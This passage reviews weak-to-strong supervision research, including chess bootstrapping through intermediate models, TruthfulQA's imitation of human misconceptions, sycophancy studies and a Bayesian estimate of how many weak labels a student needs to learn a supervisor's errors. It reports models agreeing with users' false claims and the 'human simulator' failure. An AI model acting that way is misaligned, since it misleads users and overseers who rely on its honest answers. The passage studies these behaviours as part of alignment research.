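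Large students did better on chess puzzles when they were supervised through models of intermediate size. A small model labelled puzzles for a somewhat larger one, which labelled new puzzles for the next, with two intermediate sizes before the final student. This improved PGR, especially for the largest students, and accuracy kept rising with student size instead of levelling off. The problem in chess therefore seems to come more from the gap between supervisor and student than from the student's size alone. In preliminary tests, the same method helped only slightly on the language tasks and not at all in reward modelling.

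Good results with small students may not carry over to larger ones. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that AI agents found methods with a PGR of up to 0.97 on a student with 4 billion parameters, but the one tried on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, brought no statistically significant gain, and PGR doesn't measure copying in any case. (That method had scored 0.78 on the small student, according to Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*.)

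### Imitating people is easier than imitating small models

Burns and colleagues warn against extending their agreement result to human supervisors. Their students had not learned from pretraining how small models make mistakes, but models do learn from it how people make them. A model trained on human labels might therefore learn to predict what a person would say instead of giving its own best answer, a failure researchers call the human simulator.

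Burns and colleagues conjecture that if two students are equally good at a task, the one that is better at imitating its supervisor will gain less from weak labels. Greater capability at the task could therefore increase what a student gains, while greater skill at imitation reduces it. In the 2023 experiments, making the student larger improved its capability at the task but perhaps not its skill at imitation. With human supervisors, a larger student may be better at both. Burns and colleagues suggest checking this by having children of about eight or nine supervise the strongest available models and seeing whether the results look similar.

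There is older evidence that larger models learn more human errors from text. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception or superstition. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest version of GPT-3 answered that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, while the largest answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. The largest models in each family were generally the least truthful. In the GPT-Neo/J family, the largest model was 17% less truthful than a model one-sixtieth its size.

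This trend has several possible explanations besides imitation:

- Lin and colleagues chose 437 of the questions by trying them on the largest GPT-3 and discarding those it consistently got right, which put that model at a disadvantage. But *Scaling Language Models* (2021) points out that the trend also appears in three other model families.
- An answer counted as truthful if it avoided saying anything false, so small models could score well with vague or irrelevant answers. On a multiple-choice version, where vagueness doesn't help, larger models still did worse, although no model did significantly better than guessing.
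- The wording of the questions might have confused larger models. But on trivia questions with the same wording and no misconception, larger models did better.

Imitation therefore remains a good explanation, and *Inverse Scaling* (2023) classifies the trend as "Unwanted Imitation". But nobody had fine-tuned these models on a weak supervisor's labels. The results show that large models of the time could reproduce common human errors, which supports the premise that they can predict such errors. They don't show how many of those errors a model would pick up from labels, because a model can know an error without repeating it. Lin and colleagues expected fine-tuning with a different objective to improve truthfulness more than increasing model size would.

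### Agreement with users

More evidence comes from studies of sycophancy, a model's tendency to give the answer a user wants to hear. According to *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), Perez and colleagues found in 2022 that larger language models more often repeated the answer a user preferred. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023) reports the same trend in Google's PaLM models. On questions about politics, philosophy and language research that had no correct answer, agreement with the user rose by 19.8% between the 8-billion and 62-billion-parameter models and by another 10% at 540 billion.

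One possible reason, according to Wei and colleagues, is that larger models are better at working out which answer matches the user's opinion. This is the first step in the argument that copying grows with capability, applied here to people.

They also tested instruction-tuned models on false sums. When the user gave no opinion, all but the smallest model rejected nearly every sum. When the user agreed with a false sum, the models tended to agree too, even when they were able to give the right answer.

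But training could reverse this. The researchers fine-tuned the models on claims whose truth was unrelated to the user's opinion, leaving out claims the model couldn't judge for itself. Afterwards, the larger models kept rejecting false sums even when the user endorsed them. The smallest began to agree with every false sum, perhaps because it was too weak to tell true claims from false ones. Greater capability can therefore help a model learn to ignore a person's opinion, as well as detect it.

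More recent results don't show that agreement simply grows with model size. In *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), larger models gave up correct answers less often when a user stated a wrong opinion, but the wrong opinion still lowered every model's accuracy. In *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025), models agreed with users' incorrect beliefs 63.7% of the time on average, ranging from 46.6% to 95.1% across models.

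Larger models may switch to a user's wrong answer less often because they hold their own answers more firmly, not because the user influences them less. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) measures firmness and influence separately. Firmness is the right answer's lead, meaning its log-odds over the answer the user suggests, and influence is the push, meaning how much the suggestion reduces that lead. If the push is 2, a model with a lead of 1 switches and a model with a lead of 3 does not, though the suggestion moved both equally. Raw error-copying rates have much the same problem, because they also fall when a model knows more answers, whatever its supervisor's influence.

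All 13 model versions in the study had 7 or 8 billion parameters, so it doesn't test the effect of size. But it shows that different stages of training produce different kinds of agreement. Every pretrained model already gave weight to a claim in the prompt, and more weight to a professor's claim than to an unreliable person's. The tendency to drop an answer because the user objected mostly appeared in later training.

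Newer models have also become more resistant to some forms of pressure, but not others. In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) asked 106 models about 20 personal decisions, such as what to name a cat. The study compared a neutral question with one in which the user stated a preferred choice and added "right?" In five of six model families, the oldest releases agreed with the user at least as often when "right?" was added, while the newest agreed less often. GPT-3.5 Turbo agreed 4 points more and GPT-6.1 Sol 28 points less. But when users said they had settled on a name, agreement rose in 105 of the 106 models, by an average of 24 points across all models. Newer models are usually more capable, so the study can't separate the effect of capability from that of changes in training. Its questions also have no right answers, so none of this agreement is an error.

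Training can change how often a model agrees with users even if its size stays the same. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that when users stated false beliefs, models trained for warmth had error rates 11 percentage points higher than the original models. Training on ordinary human feedback may also increase agreement. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) found that a match with the user's beliefs, biases and preferences is one of the best predictors of which answer people prefer.

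In most of these tests, the model can read the user's opinion in the prompt, as the students could in the experiment that added the supervisor's answer to every question. A student trained on weak labels normally has to infer what the supervisor would say. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) studied a situation closer to this and found that models reflected a user's perspective significantly more when earlier conversation helped them understand the user, but not when the conversation was simply longer. So how much a model copies a person depends partly on how well it can predict them, and a more capable model will probably need less information to do that.

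### How many labels it takes to learn the errors

A Bayesian argument suggests that a strong enough student, given enough labels, should eventually learn even a very weak supervisor's errors. Suppose the student weighs two explanations of the labels on a yes-or-no task. The labels could be the right answers with random mistakes, or they could be whatever this particular supervisor would say, which the student can work out exactly.

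The second explanation predicts every label. If the supervisor is wrong on a share *r* of the inputs, the first gives each correct label a probability of 1 − *r* and each wrong label a probability of *r*. On average, each label therefore favours the second explanation by

$$h(r)=r\log_2\frac1r+(1-r)\log_2\frac1{1-r}$$

bits, where one bit doubles the odds. For a supervisor that is wrong 20% of the time, this is about 0.72 bits. If the student initially considers the second explanation less likely by a factor of 2^*B*, it takes about *B* / *h*(*r*) labels to make the two equally likely.

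*B* measures how much the student would have to learn to predict the errors, beyond what it needs for the right answers. The values below are only illustrative:

| What the student has to learn | *B*, in bits | Weak labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| One simple rule, such as errors on long prompts | 20 | 28 |
| A collection of familiar human misconceptions | 10,000 | about 14,000 |
| An unfamiliar network of 100 million parameters, at one bit each | 100 million | about 139 million |

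At this error rate, 50,000 labels supply about 36,000 bits. That is enough to learn the simple rule or the misconceptions, but far too little to reconstruct the network. If small models' errors are like the network's, that would help explain why the 2023 students had trouble fitting them. If human errors are closer to the simple rule or the misconceptions, 50,000 labels could be plenty.

Greater capability can raise or lower *B*. Suppose a small student needs 5,000 bits to learn the right answers and 15,000 to learn the supervisor's answers, so *B* is 10,000. A larger student that knows the subject much better might need only 1,000 bits for the right answers. If it knows no more about the supervisor, *B* rises to 14,000, and it needs about 19,400 labels to learn the errors, compared with 13,900 for the small student. If it also understands people better and needs only 6,000 bits for the supervisor's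 answers, *B* falls to 5,000, and it needs about 6,900 labels. So copying becomes easier with capability only if the student's knowledge of the supervisor improves faster than its knowledge of the task.

The conclusion that a strong student must eventually copy its supervisor's errors depends on two assumptions. One is that the student receives as many labels as it needs and treats them all as ordinary evidence. Giving each label half the weight only doubles the number needed, but limiting the total weight of the weak labels would prevent the student from ever learning the more complicated errors. A limit equivalent to 1,000 labels, for example, would give the student at most 722 bits, which is still enough to learn the rule about long prompts because that takes only 20 bits.

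The argument also assumes that the student considers the supervisor's actual behaviour possible, however unlikely. A student can know everything the supervisor knows and still not meet this condition. Suppose a supervisor can't decide between two marking schemes and tosses a coin for each essay. A student may know both schemes but assume that whoever is marking uses the same one throughout. No number of labels will then lead it to the supervisor's real method, which it never considered possible.

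Fine-tuning a neural network isn't exact Bayesian reasoning, and a real student can learn some of the errors without learning all of them. The calculation is therefore more useful for showing which factors matter than for predicting how many labels a student needs to learn the errors. It also suggests that the contrast between imitating people and imitating small models may not last. If a student's pretraining text contains a lot of writing by models like its supervisor, that kind of supervisor is already familiar, and the student may need far fewer labels to learn its mistakes.
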